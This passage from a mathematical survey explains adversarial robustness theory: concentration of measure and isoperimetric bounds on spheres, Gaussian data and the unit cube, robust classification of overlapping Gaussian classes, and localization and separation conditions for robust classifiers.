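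### Building robust classifiers for the spheres

Standard training left errors near almost every point, but other methods can do better on the same data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) uses concentration to help the defender. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. If we link every pair of training points less than about 1.49 apart, the inner points are all linked to each other and the outer points have no links.

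Garg and colleagues compute features from this graph using eigenvectors of its Laplacian matrix, chosen so that linked points have similar values. A new point gets its features from its links to the training points. They prove that, with high probability, the features take one value on the inner sphere and another on the outer sphere, except on a fraction of the points that shrinks exponentially with n. Outside that fraction, perturbations of up to (R − 1)/8, or 0.0375 for R = 1.3, leave the features unchanged. A linear classifier that uses these features is therefore almost perfect, with or without such perturbations. A nearest-neighbour classifier, by contrast, fails on this data because a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to the inner training points than to the outer ones.

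This doesn't contradict Lévy's inequality. If the error rate falls like exp(−cn) for some constant c, then t grows like √n, and the permitted distance t/√n no longer shrinks as the dimension rises. The spectral method therefore supports the conclusion that robustness here requires a very low error rate. It also shows that a suitable method can achieve such a rate with a modest amount of data, though it uses a distance threshold chosen to suit the two spheres.

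Głuch and Urbanke (2019) instead modify any accurate classifier in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*. They cut the space at random into cells too small to contain points from both spheres, and give each cell the label that the original classifier assigns to most of the data in it. A cell gets the wrong label only if at least half of its data was misclassified, so the error rate at most doubles. An attack on a correctly labelled point can succeed only by moving it into another cell, and the probability that a random point is within r of a cell's edge is at most C·r·n for some constant C. If the original error rate is δ, the adversarial risk is therefore at most 2δ + C·r·n.

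They compare this guarantee with the best that any classifier with error rate δ could achieve, and conclude that their method is within a factor that doesn't depend on the dimension. The comparison relies on an estimate that a cap grows by a factor of about (1 + r)^n when it expands by r. This greatly overestimates the growth of caps that reach almost to the equator, as they do at fixed error rates. For n = 500, the estimate implies that a cap grows from 1% to 50% of the sphere when it expands by 0.008, but the expansion required is actually 0.104. For fixed error rates, the best possible budget shrinks like 1/√n and their guaranteed budget shrinks like 1/n, so the guarantee falls short of the optimum by a factor that grows like √n. Głuch and Urbanke themselves note that the guarantee may also be unsatisfactory when the original error rate is far below the target adversarial risk, as it was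 for the networks of Gilmer and colleagues.

### Changes that a network fails to register

All the attacks so far keep the true label and change the network's output, but an attack can also do the reverse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) considers a classifier that computes the length of a 500-dimensional input from only 490 of its coordinates and compares it with a threshold. The classifier is almost perfect on random test data because the ten missing coordinates usually contribute only about 2% of the squared length.

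An attacker can start from a point on the outer sphere and shift length from the 490 visible coordinates to the ten hidden ones. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now labels it "inner". This attack can't work from the inner sphere, because the visible length there never exceeds 1. The attacker can instead keep an inner point's visible coordinates fixed and increase the hidden ones until the point reaches the outer sphere. The true label changes, but the classifier still labels the point "inner". Jacobsen and colleagues call this second kind an invariance-based adversarial example and argue that testing for only one kind can miss important failures.

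Each attack ends at an outer point with too much of its length in the hidden coordinates. Both succeed under the error-region definition, but only the first succeeds under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions. The example distinguishes the two kinds of failure better than it shows that errors are close, since the second attack moves a typical inner point about 0.70, more than twice the gap between the spheres.

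A network can show the same insensitivity much closer to its training data. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained a very wide ReLU network on about 4,000 to 65,000 points from spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They then projected every training point onto the other sphere, a move of 0.1 that reverses the true label. The network misclassified all the projected points, although its error rate on new random points was low.

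They were interested in uniform convergence, the standard way of proving that a model's performance on its training data will carry over to new data. Such a proof bounds the gap between training error and true error for all the classifiers that training might produce, on nearly all the datasets it might use. Because both spheres are uniform, the projected points have the same distribution as an ordinary training set, so the proof can't exclude them as untypical. But the network's error on them is 100% while its true error is close to zero, so no bound of this kind can be much below 100%. The adversarial examples that Gilmer and colleagues had found would not have been enough for this argument because, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains, it needs a misclassified set that corresponds to the whole training set, not an arbitrary collection of errors.

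Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, identified the cause of the effect. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums), multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A point and its projection onto the other sphere would then always get the same label, although their true labels differ. Only a bias can separate them, and a small bias cannot do so at the training points, because training has pushed the output there strongly towards one label.

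For infinitely wide networks with a bias only at the output, Bachmann and colleagues prove that the share of projected points with the right label is either zero, the share of training points that came from the outer sphere, or one. It jumps from each value to the next as the training set grows. In experiments with 100 dimensions, the jumps occurred at the predicted training set sizes. Increasing the output bias removed the effect without any extra data, and the same remedy worked in an ordinary network with 1,000 units per layer. They therefore attribute the failure to the dataset, in which an input's label depends only on the input's length, and conclude that the failure doesn't directly extend to other data.

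## Gaussian data

On Gaussian data, errors are as close to typical inputs as on the sphere, and the bound is simpler because the dimension drops out of it. Suppose that an input's n coordinates are independent standard normal numbers and that distance is L2. If the error region has probability μ(E) = Φ(a), then

μ(E_r) ≥ Φ(a + r) for every r ≥ 0.

This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson published in 1974 and Borell published independently in 1975. Latała notes in *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures* that half-spaces attain equality. If E consists of the points whose first coordinate is at most a, its probability is Φ(a), and expanding it by r moves its flat boundary to a + r. A defender therefore does best when all the errors lie on one side of a flat boundary.

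For an error rate of 1%, a = −2.33. At least half of all inputs are then within distance 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% are within 4.65. These distances are the same in every dimension, but a typical input has length of about √n. In one dimension, 2.33 is more than twice the size of a typical input. For n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical input has length of about 55, so 2.33 is only about 4% of its length, and two random inputs are about 78 apart. When n is large, dividing every coordinate by √n makes the data nearly uniform on the unit sphere and reduces 2.33 to 2.33/√n, the distance found for the sphere.

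### Two proofs

The first proof obtains the Gaussian inequality as a limit of Lévy's inequality on the sphere, as *Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures* (2014) describes. The first n coordinates of a uniformly random point on a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions approach independent standard normal variables as N grows with n fixed.

Let A be any region of n-dimensional space, and let A* be the set of points on the sphere whose first n coordinates lie in A. Dropping coordinates never increases a distance, so any point on the sphere within r of A* has its first n coordinates within r of A. A_r is therefore at least as probable as the expansion of A* by r. By Lévy's inequality, this expansion is at least as probable as the same expansion of a cap with the same probability as A*. A cap of probability Φ(a) ends at a height of about a. The sphere is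 so large that it is almost flat at this scale, so expanding the cap by r moves its edge to about a + r. In the limit, the expanded cap has probability Φ(a + r).

Bobkov found an elementary proof that doesn't use the sphere. Let φ be the standard normal density and let I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which is the rate at which a half-space of probability p gains probability as it expands. Bobkov starts from an inequality between two numbers u and v in [0,1]:

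I((u+v)/2) ≤ ½√(I(u)² + ((u−v)/2)²) + ½√(I(v)² + ((u−v)/2)²).

We can treat u and v as the values of a function of a single coin toss. Latała explains that if an inequality of this form holds for one toss, it also holds for any number of independent tosses, and the central limit theorem then extends it to Gaussian coordinates. A region of probability p, whatever its shape, therefore grows at a rate of at least I(p). Adding up this growth over r gives the isoperimetric inequality. The rate is 0.027 per unit of distance at p = 1% but 0.40 at p = 50%, so a small error region expands slowly at first and then much faster.

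### Noise around a single photograph

Noisy copies of a single photograph can have a Gaussian distribution, even though photographs in general don't. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a correctly classified image. They assume that the noise doesn't change the correct label. If a network misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 0.23, while the noise itself has a length of about 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions.

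They tested five networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacking every copy. The median distances from the noisy copies to the errors that the attacks found were close to the maximum that the inequality allows. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs, increased these distances on CIFAR-10, mainly by lowering the error rate on noisy images. Isoperimetry therefore accounts for most of the vulnerability of real networks on these noisy images.

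It doesn't do so for the original photograph, which sits at the centre of the noise, far from a typical noisy copy. Ford and colleagues predict the photograph's distance to the nearest error by assuming that the decision boundary is flat, which makes the distance exactly −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). For most test images, the actual distance was close to this prediction. This is evidence about the shape of trained networks' boundaries, since a classifier with the same error rate in noise could have a differently shaped boundary.

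### Unequal variances

Real data varies much more in some directions than in others. Let the coordinates have a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and let σ_max be the largest standard deviation in any direction. We can generate such an input by stretching a standard Gaussian input, and the stretching multiplies distances by at most σ_max. A move of r/σ_max before the stretching therefore becomes a move of at most r, which gives

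μ(E_r) ≥ Φ(a + r/σ_max).

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, prove this and extend it to other distances, including L∞. They also show that in L2 a half-space perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance attains equality. So for an error rate of 1%, half of all inputs are guaranteed to lie within 2.33·σ_max of an error, and this guarantee is the best possible.

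A single direction with much larger variance than the rest can make this guarantee almost useless. Suppose that 3,071 of 3,072 coordinates have standard deviation 1 and the last has standard deviation 10. The typical length of an input hardly changes, from 55 to 56, but the guaranteed distance rises from 2.33 to 23.3, or 41% of that length. In general, the distance as a share of the typical length is 2.33/√k, where k is the sum of all the variances divided by the largest one, so high dimension makes errors close only if the variance is spread over many directions. In this example, k is only about 32.

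Gilmer and colleagues found that handwritten digits fail this condition. In MNIST, a collection of digit images with 784 pixel values each, most of the variance lies in the first 100 or so directions. The researchers chose a half-space that contained 1% of the training images and whose boundary was perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance. They then evaluated this half-space on the test images, without assuming that the data is Gaussian, and compared it with the errors of trained networks.

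| Error region on MNIST | Probability | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space across the direction of greatest variance | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space across a direction of low variance | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Errors of an ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Errors of an adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

Given the first row, no theorem can show that every 1% error region on MNIST is at an average distance below 6.59. The ordinary network's errors are about a fifth of that distance away, so isoperimetry can't explain its vulnerability. The adversarially trained network made twice as many errors, but they were almost four times farther away than the ordinary network's. The attack may have missed closer errors, so 5.0 is probably somewhat too high. Networks can gain a lot of robustness on MNIST without lowering their error rate, whereas they could gain little on the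 spheres.

The half-space in the first row is not the error region of any trained classifier, and nobody has shown that a learning algorithm could produce a classifier whose errors lie there. The region in the second row suggests where an ordinary network may make errors. It is a hundred times smaller than the first but about 78 times closer to a typical image, because images vary little in its direction.

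Prescott and colleagues later searched several image collections for half-spaces that expand slowly under L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, they found one that contains 5.2% of the test images, and only 6.3% after it is expanded to allow every pixel value to change by up to 8/255. They conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these collections.

### Classes that overlap

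The isoperimetric inequality gives no bound for a perfect classifier, but no classifier is perfect when the classes overlap. Suppose two equally common classes have the Gaussian distributions N(θ, I) and N(−θ, I). The same input can come from either class, so it has no single true label. Robust error here therefore means the corrupted-instance risk, which compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the class that the original input came from.

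Without an attack, the best classifier assigns each input to the nearer mean. It errs when the random part of the input carries it more than ‖θ‖ towards the other mean, which has probability Φ(−‖θ‖). Now give the attacker a budget r < ‖θ‖. One possible attack moves every input by r straight towards the other class's mean. The attacked classes are again Gaussian, with means at distance ‖θ‖ − r from the origin, so every classifier has an error rate of at least Φ(−(‖θ‖ − r)) on them. The nearest-mean classifier achieves exactly this rate against every attack within the budget, because it fails only on inputs that start less than r from its boundary or on the wrong side of it. The lowest possible robust error is therefore

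Φ(r − ‖θ‖).

For ‖θ‖ = 3, the lowest achievable error rate rises from 0.13% without an attack to 2.3% at r = 1 and 16% at r = 2. At r = 3 the attacker can make the two classes identical, so no classifier does better than guessing.

This limit depends on the distance between the classes, which may grow with the dimension. If the class means are 0.1 and −0.1 in each of 3,072 coordinates, ‖θ‖ is 5.54. The best classifier then errs on about 1.5 inputs in 100 million, and an attacker who can move each input by up to 2.33 raises its error rate only to 0.07%. If a classifier erred on 1% of each class, however, the isoperimetric bound implies that at least half the inputs would lie within 2.33 of an error, even though a far better classifier exists.

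*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) combines the two kinds of limit in one proof. For each class, the proof replaces the set of points that a classifier gets wrong with a half-space of the same probability. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the half-space expands no faster than the original set. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best test between two distributions, shows that the two half-spaces together cover the whole space. Trimming their overlap produces a linear classifier that is at least as good as the original, with or without an attack. When the classes are equally common, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error is also the most robust.

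If one class is rarer, minimising ordinary error conflicts with minimising robust error. Suppose that ‖θ‖ = 1, r = 0.5 and only 20% of inputs come from the class at θ. The boundary that minimises ordinary error is 0.69 from the origin, on the rare class's side. Minimising robust error requires moving it out to 1.39, which misclassifies more of the rare class. By Dobriban and colleagues' formulas, this move raises the ordinary error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6%.

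Unequal variances create a similar conflict even when the classes are equally common. For classes N(±θ, Σ), the classifier with the lowest ordinary error weights the coordinates by Σ⁻¹θ, which favours directions with little variance. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the weights with the lowest robust error as (Σ + τI)⁻¹θ, where τ solves τ·‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹θ‖ = r. Adding τ to every variance makes the classifier rely less on low-variance directions.

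Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations 1 and 0.1, with θ = (2, 0.3) and r = 0.3. The ordinary weights, (2, 30), give the most accurate classifier, with an error rate of 0.016%. An attack raises its error rate to 13.5%, because the classifier relies on the second coordinate, whose signal is reliable but small enough for the attacker to cancel most of it. The robust weights, about (1.9, 3.5), give an ordinary error of 0.6% and a robust error of 2.9%.

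### A bound for any two classes

The attack that shifts whole classes towards each other gives a special case of a bound that applies to any data. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) consider one input from each of two equally common classes. If the two inputs are at most 2r apart in L2, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives that point one label, so it gets at most one of the two right.

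Suppose we pair the inputs of the two classes so that as many pairs as possible are within 2r of each other. If 10 out of every 100 pairs are this close, every classifier fails on at least 10 out of every 200 inputs. Finding the best pairing is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the lowest possible robust error is exactly half the largest possible share of pairs within 2r. For N(±θ, I), that share is 2Φ(r − ‖θ‖), which gives the result derived above. They also solve the Gaussian case for any covariance matrix and many other kinds of attack.

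Unlike an isoperimetric bound, this bound can be informative even when some classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues computed it for MNIST threes and sevens, using 2,000 training images of each digit, and for two classes each from CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images. Adversarially trained networks had robust error above the bound, and training failed to converge at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Part of the gap may come from using a finite sample. A classifier can fit its boundary to 4,000 known images, so the computed bound will on average be lower than the true limit for new images.

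### Learning robust classifiers from Gaussian data

These limits describe the best classifier for a known distribution. Kumano shows that a model can also learn to approach the limit on new tasks. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. It is trained adversarially on many randomly rotated classification tasks with classes N(±θ, Σ). Given N ordinary labelled examples from a new task, a deep enough model can come within about 1/N of the lowest possible robust error without further training. A model trained without attacks can't reach that optimum, even with unlimited data. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) gives a classifier with provable L2 robustness for Gaussian classes concentrated on separate ellipsoids. The classifier assigns each input to the nearest ellipsoid,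 with corrections for the ellipsoid's shape and how common the class is.

Lange and colleagues (November 2026) assume that the inputs as a whole, rather than each class, are standard Gaussian, and they allow arbitrary labels. They measure robustness by boundary volume (the prediction-change risk), which isoperimetry bounds from below. If a classifier gives each of two labels to half the inputs, at least a fraction Φ(r) of all inputs lie within distance r of each half, so at least 2Φ(r) − 1 lie within r of both. This minimum is about 0.8r for small r, and a half-space attains it in any dimension.

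Their algorithm returns a classifier whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best classifier with boundary volume at most K·r at every r, for some constant K. The returned classifier's own boundary volume is at most a constant times K·r. For half-spaces and balls, K doesn't depend on the dimension, while for general convex sets it can grow like n^(1/4). Earlier methods matched the accuracy but could return a classifier with a large boundary volume. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) had solved this problem for a wider family of input distributions, but its accuracy guarantee was only relative to the best half-space.

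The algorithm fits a polynomial Q(x, s) to the labels, where the extra coordinate s stands for distance to the boundary. According to the paper, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed this step. The classifier thresholds Q(x, 0). In the idealised version, Q must increase in s at least as fast as it changes in any direction of x. Every input within r of x then has a value between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r), so the predicted label can change within that distance only if the threshold falls in that interval. Training keeps these intervals short on average, which keeps the boundary volume small.

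When K·r is at most of the order of ε, the running time is n raised to a power of about K²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in n for fixed K and ε, but the exponent is of the order of 100 when K = 1 and ε = 0.1. The result therefore shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible for this class of problems, but it does not provide a practical way to train a classifier.

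## Uniform and bounded-density data in the unit cube

Software usually scales pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so an image with n values is a point in the unit cube [0,1]ⁿ. If the values are independent and uniform, the probability of a region is its volume. Errors in the cube are about as close to typical inputs as they are under a Gaussian distribution. The proof uses Gaussian data as an intermediate step because no single family of sets in the cube has the smallest neighborhoods at every volume, as caps do on the sphere.

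### The best shape depends on volume and distance

For very small expansions, the region of a given volume that grows least is the one with the least boundary area inside the cube. The faces of the cube don't count as boundary, so placing a region in a corner or along an edge can reduce this area. *Relative Isoperimetry in the Three-Dimensional Cube* (Deng, Li and Liu, 2026) solves the three-dimensional case. Up to a volume of 4π/81 ≈ 0.155, the best region is an eighth of a ball centred on a corner. From there to 1/π ≈ 0.318 it is a quarter of a cylinder along an edge, and from there to one half it is a slab parallel to a face. OpenAI published a separate proof of an equivalent theorem. The full answer in higher dimensions is unknown, but *On the Isoperimetric Profile of the Hypercube* (Glaudo, 2023) proves that slabs are best in every dimension at volumes close enough to one half.

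The best shape also depends on how far the region expands in L2 distance. In a high-dimensional cube, one half contains the points whose first coordinate is at most ½. Another half, bounded by a cut across the long diagonal, contains the points whose coordinates average at most ½. Expanding by 0.1 raises the first half to 60% of the cube and the second to 63.5%, so the first is better for a defender. Expanding by 0.5 makes the first half fill the whole cube, while the second fills only 95.8%. The figures for the diagonal cut come from a normal approximation to a random point's signed distance from the cut, which has standard deviation 1/√12 ≈ 0.289.

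### Turning Gaussian vectors into uniform ones

Shafahi and colleagues avoid the question of shape by deriving a lower bound from the Gaussian inequality. If z is a standard normal variable, then Φ(z) is uniform between 0 and 1, so applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector produces a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is the normal density, which is at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The map therefore shrinks every coordinate difference, and hence every L2 distance, by a factor of at least √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

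Now let A be a region of the cube with volume Φ(a), and let B be the set of Gaussian vectors that the map sends into A. B has Gaussian probability Φ(a). By the Gaussian inequality, expanding B by √(2π)·r gives a set of probability at least Φ(a + √(2π)·r). The map sends every point of this expanded set to within r of A. Therefore

vol(A_r) ≥ Φ(a + √(2π)·r).

For an error rate of 1%, a = −2.33, so at least half the cube lies within 0.93 of an error and at least 99% lies within 1.86. These distances are the same in every dimension. For n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, two random points are typically 22.6 apart.

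The bound isn't exact. In high dimensions, half the cube lies within distance 0.67 of a 1% error region cut off perpendicular to the long diagonal, so the worst case is between 0.67 and 0.93. Glaudo examines the corresponding bound on boundary area, which comes from the same map. Apart from the empty set and the full cube, only half-cubes cut parallel to a face attain it. At every other volume, a gap remains however large the dimension, whereas the suitably rescaled sphere approaches the Gaussian limit.

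For a general Lp distance with p > 0, the map gives

vol(A_r) ≥ Φ(a + √(2πn)·r/n^(1/p*)), where p* is the smaller of p and 2.

With p = 1, an error region covering 1% of the cube is within L1 distance 0.93·√n of half the cube. For n = 3,072 this distance is about 51, while the largest possible L1 distance is 3,072. For p above 2 the formula is the same as for L2, so it is weak for L∞ attacks, whose budgets are always below 1. The formula also fails as p approaches 0, so attacks that change only a few pixels need a different proof.

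### The theorem for classes

As on the sphere, the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues covers perfect classifiers too. Let U_c be the highest value of class c's probability density, and suppose that the classifier's label c covers at most half the cube. The proof follows the same steps, except that the expansion of the other labels now leaves out a volume of at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·r), which is less than exp(−πr²)/(2πr). So with probability at least

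1 − U_c·exp(−πr²)/(2πr),

a random member of class c is either misclassified or within L2 distance r of a point with a different label.

The paper has exp(−2πr²) where it should have exp(−πr²). The error is in the last step of the lemma's proof, which bounds an integral of exp(−t²) instead of the normal tail's exp(−t²/2). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the corrected exponent and attribute the error to a typo.

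The diagonal cut is a counterexample to the printed formula. Let class c be uniform on the whole cube, so that U_c = 1, and let its label cover one side of the cut. At r = 1.2 and large n, a share of 1 − Φ(1.2·√12) ≈ 1.61 × 10⁻⁵ of the class lies more than r from the other side. The printed formula gives an upper bound of 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ on this share, which is too small, while the corrected formula gives 1.44 × 10⁻³. The correction does not change the form of the result, but it raises the budget at which the guarantee begins to apply, by a factor of about √2 when U_c is large.

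### What the density bound demands

U_c is 1 only if the class fills the cube uniformly. A class spread evenly over a smaller cube of side s has U_c = s⁻ⁿ, which grows exponentially with the dimension n. The table shows the effect for n = 3,072.

| Side s | U_c | Budget at which at most 1% of the class is safe | Typical distance between two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 22.6 |
| 0.99 | 3 × 10¹³ | 3.2 | 22.4 |
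| 0.9 | 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁹²⁴ | 26.0 | 11.3 |

Shrinking every pixel's range by 1% more than triples the distance within which the theorem guarantees a change of label. At s = 0.5, that distance is more than twice the distance between two typical members of the class, so the guarantee is not useful.

The bound is sometimes vacuous because the data allows a robust classifier. For example, if one class fills [0, 0.4]ⁿ and the other fills [0.6, 1]ⁿ, a classifier can compare the average pixel value with 0.5. No perturbation shorter than 0.1·√n, or about 5.5, can cause an error.

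In other cases, the bound gives no information even though errors are close. Suppose that all the data lies in [0, 0.5]ⁿ and that two classes each fill half of this smaller cube. Applied to the full cube, the theorem gives no information until r is about 26. But if we double every coordinate, the data fills the unit cube, U_c is only 2, and the theorem applies to the doubled distances. For a class whose label covers at most half of the smaller cube, at least 98.6% of members are then misclassified or within 0.5 of the other label in the original coordinates. Robustness depends on how the classes lie relative to each other, whereas U_c measures how spread out a class is relative to the whole cube.

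Photographs are much closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so an image class fills very little of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of each class by enclosing it in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average box had a volume of exp(−0.80·n) at 32 by 32 pixels and exp(−2.91·n) at 96 by 96.

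At the smaller size, this makes U_c at least exp(0.80·n), and the theorem is trivial for r below about 28. Attacks on real classifiers typically succeeded with a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ or less, which is a distance of at most 0.55 at this size, so the theorem can't account for them.

The boxes may be too small. The researchers made at least 30,000 altered copies for each class from only 300 seed photographs, and a 96 by 96 pixel colour image has 27,648 values. A sample barely larger than the dimension tends to understate how much a class varies in its narrowest directions, so part of the apparent shrinkage at higher resolution may be an artefact. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the theorem to apply at realistic perturbation sizes.

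### Ways round the bound, and the replies

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways a classifier might avoid the limits in their theorems. The most serious is that images may lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the cube. Such a surface has zero volume, so U_c is infinite. They respond that one can thicken the surface by adding a little uniform noise to every pixel, and then attack the noisy images.

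Adding noise to the images makes U_c finite but leaves it far too large. If the noise changes each pixel by up to 8/255, the noisy copies of one image fill a cube of side 16/255 ≈ 0.063. For n = 3,072, the theorem gives only a trivial bound for r below about 52, which is close to the unit cube's diagonal of 55.4. Using a million images instead of one lowers ln U_c, which is about 8,500, by at most 14. Any guarantee would also apply to the noisy images, not the originals.

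A classifier might instead answer "don't know" over most of the cube and reserve its class labels for small regions around the data. Shafahi and colleagues accept that this can avoid wrong labels, but object that an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. This matters less in applications where a person reviews the uncertain cases, because the attacker then wastes the reviewer's time but doesn't get a false answer accepted.

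The regions with class labels would have to be extremely small, though. Even if the wrong labels together covered only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the cube, half of all points in the cube would lie within a distance of 8.5 from them. Abstention therefore helps most when the classes occupy exponentially little volume, and in that case the assumption of bounded density fails.

They also suggest reducing the dimension of the input before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression, provided that this doesn't raise U_c much or lose accuracy. This may improve a particular classifier, but the original bound still applies, because compressing an image and then classifying it still assigns a label to every point of the original cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found a modest benefit in experiments. For a classifier built on the pretrained image model CLIP, at 400 by 400 pixels, JPEG compression increased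 the L2 distance needed to fool it on 90% of seed images by a factor of about 1.4, while adversarial training increased it by a factor of about 2.1.

One theorem by Shafahi and colleagues needs no density bound, but its conclusion is weaker. If the label c covers less than half the cube and the class occupies a volume of at least ½·exp(−πr²), then at least one member of the class is within r of a point with a different label. They observe that at r = √n, any class containing a cube of side e^(−π) ≈ 0.043 meets the volume condition for large n. But √n is the length of the cube's diagonal, so an attacker with that budget can reach every point in the cube.

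### Robust classifiers require localized data

The theorem's obstacle to robustness disappears when the density is exponentially large. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed conversely that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must put nearly all its probability in a very small volume. They called this property concentration, but in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) they renamed it localization to distinguish it from concentration of measure. For example, the uniform distribution on [0, a]ⁿ becomes more localized as a shrinks, but its concentration function for Hamming distance stays the same.

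The 2023 theorem applies to data in the unit ball with L2 distance, and it uses the corrupted-instance risk. If a classifier has risk at most δ at budget r, then for at least one class, a set of volume at most C·exp(−nr) contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability. Here C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

The proof takes a class whose own risk is at most δ. Let R be the region with its label, and let S be the points of R that are at least r from every other label. S holds at least 1 − δ of the class. Adding a ball of radius r around every point of S gives a set that still lies inside R. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality then gives

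vol(R)^(1/n) ≥ vol(S)^(1/n) + r·vol(unit ball)^(1/n).

Since R fits inside the unit ball, the last term is at least r·vol(R)^(1/n). Rearranging gives vol(S) ≤ (1 − r)ⁿ·vol(R), which is at most exp(−nr)·vol(R).

Pal and colleagues add that if all K classes are equally common, each must be localized, with Kδ in place of δ. They infer that natural image classes are probably localized too, because people reliably classify slightly altered photographs.

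The claim about every class depends heavily on a technical assumption. The proof requires that no perturbation of length r can take an input outside the unit ball, so all the data must lie in a ball of radius 1 − r. The volume of this smaller ball is already at most exp(−nr) times the unit ball's. When the classes are equally common, C is the volume of the largest label region, which is at least 1/K of the ball. The theorem therefore improves on what the assumption alone implies by at most a factor of K.

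The same paper gives an example on the unit sphere, which has no boundary. In the first class, the distance from a fixed point P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 radians. The second class is uniform on the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common. The density of the first class is unbounded at P, so the class theorem for the sphere gives no guarantee.

The classifier in the example puts its boundary at the edge of the first class, so half of that class is within 0.05 of it. A boundary 0.5 radians from P is much better. For n = 100, no member of the first class is within 0.4 of that boundary, and fewer than one in ten billion members of the second class are within 0.4 of the region given the first label. One compact class is therefore enough for a very robust classifier to exist, even though the second class fills almost the entire sphere, when the second label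 can have nearly all the remaining space.

On the cube, the class theorem gives a necessary condition without the boundary assumption. If the label c covers at most half the cube, the safe points have volume at most exp(−πr²)/(2πr). A classifier that protects a share 1 − δ of the class must fit that share into this volume. For n = 150,528 and r = 10, the volume is about 10⁻¹³⁸. A cube with that volume has sides of 0.998, so the condition is less restrictive than it looks. The 2024 paper makes the same kind of argument for attacks that change a limited number of pixels.

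### Separation is what suffices

Localization alone can't guarantee robustness, because two classes might occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on the distance between classes. If each class k has a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability lies within 2r of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has a robust risk of at most δ + γ.

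The classifier gives label k to every point that is within r of S_k and not within r of any other class's set, and it labels the remaining points arbitrarily. If an attacker moves a point x in S_k that is more than 2r from the other sets by at most r, the new point is within r of S_k and more than r from the other sets, so its label remains k. The argument fails only for members of class k that are outside S_k or within 2r of another set, and these have a total probability of at most δ + γ. The 2024 paper proves the result for any distance.

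This proof does not use the volume of S_k. The classifier is robust because the sets are separated, and in L2 separation is also necessary. By the midpoint argument of Bhagoji and colleagues, safe points from different classes must be more than 2r apart, so the safe points of a robust classifier form separated sets of the kind the proof requires. In a high-dimensional space, small volume is a consequence of robustness, not a cause of it. This explains how Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could find strongly localized image classes even though attacks became easier at higher resolutions. They measured how much volume the classes fill, and describe measuring their separation as generally intractable.

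Later work tries to make the condition usable. *Concave Certificates* (2026) replaces volume with a condition on the training examples and shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient for robustness on a finite training set. Finding the required sets is NP-hard, however, so no efficient general method is known. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* avoids the search by using the ellipsoids of its Gaussian classifier as the sets, so one can check localization and separation from the class means and covariances.

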